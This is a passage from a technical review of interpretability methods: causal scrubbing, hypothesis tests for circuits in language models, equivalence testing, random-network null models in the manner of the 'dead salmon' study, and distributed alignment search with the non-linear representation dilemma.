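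These experiments are strong evidence that the standard account was too simple for this model. They are weaker evidence for any particular algorithm, because the hypotheses are mostly about which paths carry information, not what the information means. The percentages also can't be compared with those for parentheses, because they depend on the baseline. If the baseline had been shuffled answers with a loss of 1.0, for example, removing all of the induction heads' information would have scored 94%.

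### What a high score can hide

A researcher can score 100% by proposing that everything in the network matters, since this permits no swaps. Treating the whole network as a single node that computes the correct answer also scores 100%. Swaps then exchange outputs only between inputs with the same answer, so the average loss does not change. Faithfulness therefore has to be weighed against the strength of the hypothesis, as with the trivial model in the experiments by Pîslar and colleagues. Redwood prefers more specific hypotheses, other things being equal, but left open how to define specificity.

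One possible remedy is to penalize size. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) searches for circuits by minimizing task loss and circuit size together, then compares the sizes of circuits that reach the same loss. This prevents a researcher from succeeding by including everything. But size is an imperfect measure of specificity, because a hypothesis with a single node labelled "balanced" is as small as possible without being specific.

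*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on small programs whose workings were known. The method often worked well. When all 24 possible orders were tried as hypotheses for a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, the error grew with the number of wrong steps. But when a program compared 1/x with 1/y, the hypothesis that it compared x with y directly also passed perfectly, because the two calculations always agree on positive numbers. Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed the method, replied in the discussion of that study that scrubbing can tell two sorting methods apart if the hypothesis breaks the sorting into steps. He is right, but this only helps with steps the researcher has spelled out. Scrubbing also cannot separate two features that always coincide in the data.

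Errors can cancel as well. In another of the study's examples, a program should add three digits and a final number that is either +1 or −1, but it always returns 2 too many. The false hypothesis is that the final number does not matter. Half of the random swaps leave that number unchanged, so the error is still 2. A quarter raise the error to 4, and a quarter reduce it to 0. The average is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. (A simpler example in the study has a program that does no better than shuffled answers. Loss recovered is then zero divided by zero.)

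The parentheses experiment had a similar result. When the researchers made hypothesis D more specific by splitting the depth head's input into parts and sampling each part separately, the score rose from 77% to 84%. It should have fallen, because the new hypothesis permitted more swaps. Drawing the parts from different strings had diluted the stray signals that caused false alarms, so they concluded that the gain was not legitimate.

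Redwood's main reply to such cases is an adversarial check, in which a second person or an algorithm may add detail to the hypothesis. A large change in the score shows that the original hypothesis left out something important. In the parentheses example, the adversary would require the parts to come from the same string, which brings the score back to 77%. One unsolved problem is how to combine two hypotheses that redraw the network's graph in incompatible ways.

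Making the hypothesis more detailed would not expose the faulty adding program, because restoring the final number to it leaves the average error at 2. A stricter adversary could choose the worst permitted swap instead of a random one. Always replacing the final number with +1 gives an average error of 3, which lowers loss recovered to 75% with the study's baseline of 6.

### The true answers or the original network

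Looking at each input separately would also have caught the adding program, since half of the swaps changed its output. Several critics have therefore asked why Redwood compares the average losses of the scrubbed and original networks instead of comparing their outputs directly, for example by KL divergence.

Shlegeris answered that researchers often want to explain the average loss. They may want to know why a model does well on a test set so they can judge whether it will do well elsewhere. Networks also contain random interference between features, and an explanation that leaves out this noise would have a high KL divergence even if it captured everything useful. Comparing outputs is also incomplete, because a hypothesis can omit two mechanisms that cancel each other and still reproduce every output.

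These are good reasons to use the loss when studying why a network performs well. They are less convincing when the claim is that the network implements an algorithm, because that claim also covers the network's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit chooses the correct name on most of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. Scoring against the true answers would count this in the circuit's favour, even though the circuit fails to reproduce the model's behaviour. Researchers can easily report comparisons with both the true answers and the model's outputs. If the average loss barely changes but many individual outputs do, increases in loss on some inputs may be cancelling decreases on others.

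### Scrubbing compared with interchange interventions

Interchange interventions make the same swap in the algorithm and the network, so they can test swaps that should change the answer. Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which swaps to allow in the network, and none of those swaps should change the answer.

The one-sided network from the section on approximate abstraction shows what this can miss. That network answers "true" whenever the left pair differs. Suppose it also has neurons that register whether the right pair matches, but these neurons don't affect its output. Under the full hypothesis for hierarchical equality, every permitted swap preserves the left equality, so the scrubbed network gives its original answer on every run. No choice of inputs would reveal that the network never uses the right equality, but an interchange of the right equality reveals this whenever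 the swap should change the answer. If half the source inputs have a matching right pair, the IIA for that variable is 50%.

A reader of the original post suggested adding swaps that should change the behaviour. A co-author replied that this might be a good idea, but that such swaps could put the network into states that ordinary inputs never produce, so even a correct hypothesis might fail. This concern is reasonable, but it also applies to scrubbing, since testing the final parentheses hypothesis involved combining up to 51 inputs in a single run, which creates states that no single input would produce.

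Scrubbing is stricter in other respects. It tests the claim that nothing outside the alignment matters by replacing everything there with activations from random inputs, whereas an interchange leaves it running on the base input. Scrubbing also gives each path its own inputs, so it can mix more inputs in one run than ordinary interchanges can.

Causal scrubbing is also harder to apply than an interchange, which can use any source input. Scrubbing requires another input with exactly the same value of the variable, and there may not be one. Redwood Research gives the example of a web text with a particular first and last name at three particular positions. The data probably contain no other text with that name at those positions. The standard method also doesn't allow swaps between nearly equal values of a continuous variable. Redwood experimented with a version that weights swaps by similarity,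 but had not settled how to combine hypotheses within it.

### A rejection rule for loss recovered

An error bar is easy to calculate by combining the standard errors in the parentheses table. The 95% interval for hypothesis B is roughly 91.6% to 94.4%, and B's loss is more than four standard errors below that of hypothesis A. This calculation treats the errors as independent and roughly normal, which is somewhat optimistic because a few very confident mistakes can dominate the average loss. The confidence sequences Asiaee describes need scores between 0 and 1, so a researcher using them would have to cap the loss or count errors instead.

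Deciding what result should count against a hypothesis is harder. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the usual reading, in which a loss that stays "largely unchanged" supports the hypothesis and a "significant increase" means it is incomplete or incorrect. If "significant" means statistically significant, this standard rejects almost every hypothesis, because with enough runs even a trivial increase would be significant. It would reject hypothesis B, under which the loss is about ten standard errors above the untouched network's.

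A more informative null hypothesis is that the named variable is irrelevant. To test this, the researcher could keep the same graph but randomly reassign which inputs are grouped as interchangeable, without changing the group sizes. Repeating this 999 times would give a distribution of scores for meaningless variables. If nine of those scores matched or beat the real one, the p-value would be (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. This would complement formal tests against random circuits, because the parts of the network stay fixed and only their supposed meaning changes.

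Redwood ran one comparison of this kind. Hypothesis C, in which the first-layer head supplies the count, scored 88%. When Redwood took the head's output from a random string instead, the score was still 84%, so the evidence that the head supplies the count is the four-point difference.

A researcher can also test loss recovered against a minimum fixed in advance, as with IIA. Hypothesis B passes a minimum of 90% when the baseline is shuffled answers. But if the baseline is constant guessing, the same losses give a score of 48%, and the hypothesis fails. The choice of baseline affects the score far more here than sampling error does, so the researcher has to fix the baseline in advance too.

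*Causal Scrubbing* gives no cut-off score for accepting an explanation. In later comments on the paper, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but he did not know whether lower scores meant "mostly right" or "basically useless". He also reported that the team got mediocre results on IOI, and that the negative findings helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research. Two case studies and IOI are too little evidence for his verdict on the whole field, but the results do show that plausible explanations can be seriously incomplete.

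Shlegeris suggested using loss recovered to search for explanations, and then judging them by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs on which the network fails. Gao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on small models of Python code, which they trained with most weights set to zero. They replaced the components left out of a circuit with averages, and they acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. In one model, they found a circuit that estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and the full model did fail in this way. The same inputs also made ordinary models of similar ability fail. This suggests that those models may use a similar method, but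 other ways of tracking brackets could also fail on long lists.

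## Testing against random circuits and random networks

Whether a faithfulness of 87% is impressive depends partly on how well an arbitrary circuit in the same model would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised five hypothesis tests for circuits, two of which compare a circuit with random ones. They describe a circuit as a set of connections, each carrying one component's output to another. To run a circuit alone, they replace the values on all other connections, usually with values from a corrupted prompt. To knock a circuit out, they replace the values on its connections and leave the others unchanged.

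### The five tests

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Reference | Conclusion on rejecting the null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit beats the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | Distance of the observed share from one half | A true share of 60% | Circuit and model do not perform equally well |
| Independence | Scores without the circuit are unrelated to the full model's scores | A general measure of dependence | The same scores, paired at random | The rest of the network still holds information about the task |
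| Minimality | A connection matters more than over 90% of irrelevant ones | Share of irrelevant connections it beats | Connections on random paths added to the circuit | The circuit contains an unnecessary connection |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits it beats | Random circuits of a chosen size | The circuit beats at least 90% of such circuits |
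| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | Random circuits from the whole model, or only from outside the circuit | Removing the circuit is unusually damaging |

In the equivalence test, the circuit "beats" the model on an input if it scores higher on the task, for example by giving the right name a larger lead. If θ is the probability of this, the null hypothesis is

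$$\left|\theta-\tfrac12\right|<\varepsilon$$

with a tolerance ε of 0.1 in the experiments.

To test independence, the experimenter records two scores for each input, one from the full model and one from the model with the circuit knocked out. If the circuit alone performs the task, the two scores should be unrelated. The test statistic, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, detects any form of dependence, not only linear dependence. Shuffling one list of scores many times gives the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis of independence. The test is very strict. If GPT-2 is biased toward some names, both scores will vary with the names, and the circuit can fail even though nothing outside it helps solve the task.

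The minimality test measures a connection's importance by the average absolute change in the score that removing it causes. Judging whether that change is large requires comparing it with the effect of removing irrelevant connections, but nobody knows which of the circuit's own connections are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path from input to output, assume that it contributes nothing, and remove one of its new connections. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit, and correct for the number of connections they test.

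The tests for sufficiency and partial necessity compare the circuit with 100 random circuits built from random paths. To pass, it must beat at least 96 of them. A circuit that truly beats 90% of random circuits would beat at least 96 of the 100 only 2.4% of the time, but it would beat at least 95 about 5.8% of the time, just over the 5% limit. Larger random circuits make the tests harder to pass, because they may happen to contain the whole circuit under test.

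### Results on six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested four circuits that researchers had found in trained models and two that are correct by construction. Those two come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens in a sequence that are "x".

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs on which circuit beats model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
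|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | pass, by construction | pass (1.000 for both) | pass |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass (0.669) | pass |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail (0.01) | pass, but disputed |
| IOI | fail (24%) | fail (0.01) | fail |
| Greater-than | fail (7%) | fail (0.000) | fail |

In the original table, a tick means that the null hypothesis was not rejected and the circuit passed, although the caption mistakenly defines a tick as a rejected null. In the independence test, the circuits with a tick have p-values of 0.669 or above, far too high to reject the null, while those with a cross have p-values of 0.01 or below. The text also counts keeping the null as passing.

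The docstring circuit's only pass is also doubtful because the paper reports it inconsistently. The table and the main text list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix lists only induction and the hard-coded circuits as passing. According to the appendix, fewer than half of the docstring connections differ significantly from the random ones.

For the circuits that failed minimality, Shi and colleagues removed connections one at a time, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about 50% in the greater-than circuit without losing much faithfulness. In IOI, faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell as they removed connections, probably because the circuit includes heads that push the output away from the right answer.

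All four discovered circuits did much better on sufficiency. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. The difference between 90% and 30% may reflect the circuits' size more than their quality. If each connection had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of a 100-connection circuit only about three times in 100,000. The induction and docstring circuits are small and come from small models, so a random circuit is more likely to contain them.

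A circuit can also beat random circuits while explaining only part of the task. Asiaee found that restoring three name mover heads recovers almost all of the IOI behaviour, and a circuit with little more than those heads would probably beat most random circuits of its size.

In the partial necessity test, knocking out any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than knocking out random circuits from the rest of the model. When the random circuits came from the whole model, the docstring circuit no longer passed. For IOI and greater-than, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. In IOI, this is presumably because the components outside the circuit favour the wrong name, whereas knocking out the entire model amounts to running it on a prompt with different names, which should give neither original name much of a lead. The effect disappeared when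 Shi and colleagues used zeros as replacement values, so they warn against judging a circuit by knockout damage alone.

### When weak data help a circuit pass

A circuit passes the sufficiency test only if the evidence is strong enough to reject the null. It passes the equivalence test unless the evidence is strong enough to reject the null, so a small or noisy sample makes this test easier to pass.

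Suppose a circuit beats the model on 70% of inputs, which is well outside the tolerance, and a researcher tests it on 20 inputs. The test rejects equivalence only if the circuit beats the model on at least 17 of them or at most 3. This happens only 10.7% of the time, so the circuit passes about 89% of the time. With 200 inputs, it would pass only about 10% of the time.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the general mistake as treating a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence of no difference. This mistake is common, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

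The repair, known as equivalence testing, is to make non-equivalence the null hypothesis:

$$H_0:\ \theta\le\tfrac12-\varepsilon \quad\text{or}\quad \theta\ge\tfrac12+\varepsilon$$

The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against each limit, and claim equivalence only if both reject. For tests at the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the tolerance. Drug regulators use the same rule to decide whether two versions of a drug are interchangeable, requiring the interval for the ratio between them to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

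The table compares the two approaches for the circuit above and for one that is exactly level with the model.

| True share of inputs on which circuit wins | Number of inputs | Passes with equivalence as the null | Passes with non-equivalence as the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | over 99% | never |
| 70% | 20 | 89% | never |
| 50% | 200 | over 99% | 77% |
| 70% | 200 | about 10% | almost never |

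With 20 inputs, ruling out a true share of 60% takes at most 7 wins, and ruling out 40% takes at least 13. No result does both, so even a perfectly matched circuit has to wait for more data. A formula that Lakens gives for comparing two groups can be adapted to estimate how much:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta/2})^2\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single result, which is 0.5 for a win or loss at even odds. For a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of passing, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282, so the test needs about 214 inputs for a perfectly matched circuit. It needs about 600 for a circuit whose true win rate is 55%, which is within the tolerance.

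Even with the changed null, the test cannot handle ties, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The hard-coded circuits give exactly the same outputs as their models, so they never beat them, and their share of wins is zero, as far from one half as it can be. The two passes for equivalence are therefore based on how the circuits were built. Counting wins also ignores how large the differences are. A circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails, while one that loses badly on half of the inputs and wins narrowly on the other half passes.

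Setting a margin on the difference in scores would usually be better. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the IOI circuit favored the correct name over the other name by an average of 0.46 logits less than the full model did. If the standard error were 0.02, the 90% confidence interval for this shortfall would run from 0.43 to 0.49, so the circuit would pass with a margin of 0.5 but not with one of 0.4.

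The margin therefore decides the result, so the researcher has to set it in advance, as with a threshold for IIA. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on something substantive, such as a known level of noise. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) does roughly this when comparing two kinds of probe across ten models. Its margin of 0.03 is twice a tolerance the study had measured elsewhere. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin the data support, which would be 0.49 in the IOI example. Reporting the margin this way suits circuit research well because there is no agreed limit on how large a shortfall is acceptable, and readers can compare the figure with their own standard.

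Even so, the four discovered circuits' failures on equivalence stand, because that test was biased in their favour. Induction's pass on independence is weaker evidence. The induction data had 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real differences. If the correlation between the two sets of scores was exactly zero, equivalence testing with 40 sequences could rule out only correlations stronger than about 0.26 in either direction. The pass is therefore compatible with the rest of the network still doing a modest part of the task.

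### The dead salmon

A random circuit is still part of a trained network, so a more basic check is to apply the whole method to a system that cannot contain what the researcher is looking for, as a 2009 brain-imaging study did with a dead fish.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides space. The difference was significant at the 0.001 level in 16 voxels, several of which formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

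About eight voxels should reach that level by chance. Scanner noise tends to be similar in neighbouring voxels, so false positives come in clumps. Bennett and colleagues found no significant voxels after correcting for the number of tests, even at a much more lenient threshold.

According to a blog post by Bennett quoted in Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), he suggested analysing the salmon data in early 2008, while he and a colleague were preparing a presentation on false positives. The experiment mocked a real practice, running many tests without correcting for them. In the journal article that followed, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging studies from 2008 had made the correction. The share was between 60% and 75% in five journals, and 9 out of 42 at one conference poster session.

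Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Go Figure* that the salmon study's message was that researchers should correct for multiple tests and that doing so works. People often cite the study for the broader claim that brain imaging is unreliable. Taylor and colleagues partly blame the study's only figure for this, because it shows the fish's brain before the correction but not after. When they scanned another fish, they also got spurious clusters that vanished with correction.

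### The Monte Carlo test with random networks

A network with random weights is the interpretability equivalent of a dead salmon. It has learned nothing, so any explanation a method finds in it must come from something other than training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes an easy version of the problem from a harder one. In the easy version, a researcher checks many activations of a random network for correlations with sentiment and finds a few by luck, which a standard correction for the number of tests removes. In the harder version, the effect is real and far above chance, but a random network produces it too, so no such correction can remove it.

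The paper's remedy is a Monte Carlo test:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score, T_obs. This could be a probe's accuracy, a circuit's faithfulness or an IIA.
2. Create B random networks of the same design.
3. Apply the whole method to each of them, including any search or fitting, and record the scores T_1 to T_B.
4. Calculate the p-value as

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

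where # counts the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

The added 1s count the trained network itself, which under the null hypothesis is one more draw from the same source. It is then equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest possible p-value. That minimum is 0.048 with 20 random networks, 0.0099 with 100, and 0.001 with 999. Without the added 1s, a p-value can be exactly zero, which no finite number of draws can justify. The independence test of Shi and colleagues omits them, and its p-value for greater-than is reported as 0.000.

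Fitting the method from scratch to each random network matters most when the method is flexible, because random networks can reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) if the alignment is flexible enough.

*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to probes on three tasks, using 100 random networks for each. The first probe predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the activations of the language model BERT. It did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can presumably learn that "terrible" indicates a negative review even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

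The second probe predicted parts of speech. Studies usually find that BERT's middle layers represent these best, and in this test only the middle layers beat the random networks. The paper notes that the other layers may still hold this information, because much of it is already present in the individual words and survives random layers.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m. The random networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and had random weights only in the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random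 ones, so its layers add some geographic information beyond what the embeddings contain. Comparing the trained model only with guessing would have wrongly attributed the embeddings' share to the layers as well.

The sentiment result needs the same caution as the equivalence test. Failing to beat the random networks does not show that BERT's layers are no better than random ones for sentiment, and the gap grew in the later layers. An interval estimate of the gap would be more informative than a pass-or-fail result.

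### What each null excludes

*The Dead Salmons* lists several possible nulls besides a random network. Each preserves some features of the original experiment and destroys others, so each rules out a different rival explanation of a high score.

| Null | What it preserves | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuit of equal size | The trained network | Any circuit this large would do as well |
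| Random weights throughout | The network's design, the inputs and the method | The design, the inputs or a flexible method produce the score without training |
| One reinitialized layer | All the other trained layers | The rest of the network produces the score and this layer adds nothing |
| Rotated activations | The information in a layer, but not which neurons carry it | Any set of directions would do as well as the chosen neurons |
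| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The method can fit labels that have nothing to do with the input |

Some of these nulls are useless for certain methods. Rotating the activations is a sensible check on a claim about individual neurons, but a typical linear probe can learn to undo the rotation, so its score doesn't change. The same is true of an alignment method such as DAS, which searches for the best rotation anyway. Reinitializing one layer can be too easy to beat if the score depends on the network's output, because the later layers then receive activations unlike any in training.

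Shuffled labels can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical quantities in the activations of networks trained to solve equations from physics. These quantities vary smoothly over space and time, and so do the activations of almost any network. Shuffling destroys the smoothness, so every quantity the study examined beat the shuffled version by more than five standard deviations. The study therefore compares each quantity's score with the scores from five untrained networks and at least 15 networks trained on other equations, and counts it as a finding if it exceeds their 95th percentile. This threshold is slightly more lenient than it sounds. With 20 comparison networks, a score can exceed the 95th percentile even if one network scores higher, which gives a Monte Carlo p-value of 2/21, or 0.095.

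Changing the labels can also test the score itself. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, made massive changes to the labels used to judge descriptions of individual neurons, and many commonly used scores stayed the same. Researchers cannot use such a score to tell a good description from a bad one, whichever null model they compare it against.

The main objection to random networks is that they are too easy to beat, and *The Dead Salmons* itself calls the test a low bar. A random network usually cannot do the task, so a trained network may beat it whichever algorithm the trained network uses. For example, the one-sided network for hierarchical equality has an IIA of 0.95, while an untrained network that always answers "true" would score 0.905 on the same swaps. If none of 99 untrained networks scored above 0.905, the one-sided network would beat them all with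 a p-value of 0.01, even though it lacks half of the hypothesized algorithm.

The objection is right about claims that a network implements a particular algorithm. It is less convincing as a reason to skip the test, because a probe with accuracy far above chance failed it at every layer of BERT. The test also takes little compute, since the random networks need no training. But a researcher who wants to claim an algorithm needs harder comparisons, ideally with networks that solve the same task equally well by a different method. For small tasks, she can deliberately train such networks, such as the digit classifiers that rely on ink colour, and check whether her hypothesized algorithm scores lower on them than on the network she is trying to explain.

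## When the alignment is fitted to the data

Researchers don't know beforehand where a trained network stores a variable such as "left equality", so they search for the alignment that makes the network agree best with the hypothesized algorithm, then report that agreement as evidence. How much of the agreement comes from the network rather than the search depends on how flexible the alignment is and which data they use to score it.

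### Distributed alignment search

Most of this work uses distributed alignment search (DAS), the method with which Geiger and colleagues found the two equalities along directions after groups of neurons had fitted badly. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many directions each variable gets. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Draw a base input and a source input, and use the algorithm to work out the answer that the swap should produce.
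3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply the activations by a rotation matrix R.
4. In the rotated base activations, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the source.
5. Rotate back and let the later layers compute an answer.
6. Measure how far this answer is from the algorithm's, adjust R slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with many more pairs.
7. Fix R and calculate the IIA on swaps that played no part in the training.

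Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top} P R\,\big(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here h stands for the activations, and P keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that computes logical "and". Its two hidden units hold the inputs x1 and x2 rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the units add up to more than 1.8. When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the base's first input with the source's gives the algorithm two 1s, so it outputs "true". The units hold (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source, so replacing the first unit's value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false". Undoing the rotation first turns the activations back into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate and rotating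 again gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". Swapping single units fails on two of the 32 possible swaps, a problem that swapping rotated coordinates avoids entirely.

In this example the right rotation is obvious from the weights, but in a real network DAS has to find it using only the answers that the algorithm predicts.

### What a held-out score tests

A rotation of one layer of BERT, with 768 activations, has 294,528 free parameters, so some of the agreement on the training swaps may come from fitting chance patterns in them. In an extreme case, Sutter and colleagues used a map more flexible than a rotation to align a network trained on hierarchical equality with the algorithm that only carries x1 forward. With 1,000 training swaps, the IIA on those swaps was over 0.99. With 1,280,000, it never exceeded 0.55, even on the training swaps. The map had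 evidently memorized the 1,000 swaps, since there was no general pattern that it could fit.

Scoring on held-out swaps guards against this, but "held-out" can mean several things.

| New in the test | What a high score rules out | What can still produce a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings of familiar inputs | Memorized swaps | A separate rule for each familiar input |
| Inputs built from familiar names or objects | Memorized inputs | A separate rule for each familiar name |
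| Names or objects | Rules tied to particular names | Rules tied to the wording or to word positions |
| Templates | Rules tied to the wording | A direction that carries over to new text but that the network does not use for the task |

Splitting the pairs at random is the easiest method, but it gives the weakest test. With 100 inputs there are 9,900 ordered pairs, and if a researcher holds out a fifth of them, every input will almost certainly still appear in training. To test on new inputs, she has to split the inputs first. If she uses 80 inputs for training and 20 for testing, she gets 6,320 training pairs and 380 test pairs. She has to discard the other 3,200 pairs because they mix the two groups.

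It is usually unclear which row of the table a published score belongs to. The Alpaca tests with a new price range and added text come close to the bottom row. The 2023 DAS scores don't belong to any row because they were calculated on the training data.

### Any algorithm on any network

A rotation is still a narrow kind of map. Sutter and colleagues proved what happens if researchers allow any reversible function in its place, so that they recode the activations, swap coordinates of the recoded version, and translate back. Their theorem has five assumptions:

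- The possible inputs are countable. This holds for text and for digital images, though not for networks that accept arbitrary real numbers.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a coordinate to spare in each layer.
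- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. Among 1,280,000 inputs to their trained equality network, they also found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in theory for language models with very large vocabularies, although it seems to hold in practice.

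The proof is easiest to follow on hierarchical equality with three kinds of object, which has 81 inputs and so 81 patterns of activation in a given layer. The first step is to recode the patterns so that each coordinate alone identifies the input, for example by giving every input its own number in every coordinate. The coordinate assigned to left equality then determines whether the two left objects are equal, along with everything else about the input.

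A swap combines this coordinate from the source with the other coordinates from the base, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations. In 81 of them the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing, and the network is right because it solves the task. No input produces the other 6,480 combinations, so the map can translate them back into any activations. Each combination identifies its base and source, which determine the algorithm's answer, so the map can translate it into activations that lead the network to that answer.

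The general proof repeats this layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to carry information about earlier variables forward. There are only countably many combinations, and uncountably many activation patterns lead to each answer, so each combination can have its own pattern and the map remains reversible.

The map is in effect a lookup table with 6,480 entries, and the network only turns the looked-up activations into an answer. Any algorithm for a task can therefore be mapped to any network that solves the task. With unrestricted maps, saying that a network implements an algorithm means only that they give the same answers. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, since linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can find the variables of any algorithm that solves the task.

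Philosophers of mind have a similar problem. Early proposals held that a physical system implements an algorithm if some mapping takes its states to the algorithm's states, but "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers to require more (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). The paper also gives an example showing that the mapping needs little freedom for the problem to arise. Suppose a system for hierarchical equality stores the left equality and the final answer, but not the right equality. The right equality is true exactly when the two stored values match, so a reversible recoding turns "left equality, final answer" into "left equality, right equality". Under this recoding, the system implements the usual algorithm.

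A rotation could not do this if the system stored its two values along separate directions. Changing the left equality while keeping the right one fixed must flip the final answer, from "true" to "false" on some inputs and the reverse on others. But swapping along a fixed direction pushes the stored answer the same way every time the left equality changes from "false" to "true".

### High scores on untrained networks

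The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a sample or that it would work on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. For the non-linear maps, they used reversible neural networks, whose size they could vary.

The new experiments on hierarchical equality used a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. In the original DAS results, the IIA for the algorithm with both equalities fell from 1.00 in the first layer to about 0.50 in the third, which suggested that the network computes the equalities early and then discards them. Rotations gave a similar pattern in the new experiments. With the non-linear map, the IIA was close to 1 in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the network computes the equalities. On networks with random weights, which answer at chance (50%), the most complex map reached an IIA of over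 0.80 on held-out swaps in the best of five runs.

Another experiment is more informative because it was known which algorithm each network implemented. The task was to decide whether x3 equals x4 and at least one of two other pairs also matches. One algorithm computes an "and" of x3 = x4 with each of the other pairs, then joins the two results with an "or". The other computes the "or" of the two other pairs, then joins the result to x3 = x4 with an "and". Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, each to implement one of the algorithms in its second layer. When the alignment maps were rotations, the correct algorithm scored perfectly on both networks, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 on one and 0.65 on the other. With non-linear maps, the correct and wrong algorithms scored almost the same.

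The IOI experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesized algorithm had one variable, recording whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their IIA was lower after training than before.

In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model did not begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. Rotations scored nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the comparison on five versions of this model trained from different random seeds, the non-linear map failed on one of them, probably because its training had not converged.

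Rotations are also somewhat vulnerable. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained equality networks. It did no better than chance when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose when the layer was far larger than the 16-number input. They took this as a check that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. The small-layer result supports that, but the large-layer result is evidence against it, since a wide layer contains more random structure that a rotation can fit.

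### Charging for complexity

One reply to the dilemma is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. One proposal from that debate was to measure description length, the number of bits needed to write down the map plus the number needed to correct its mistakes.

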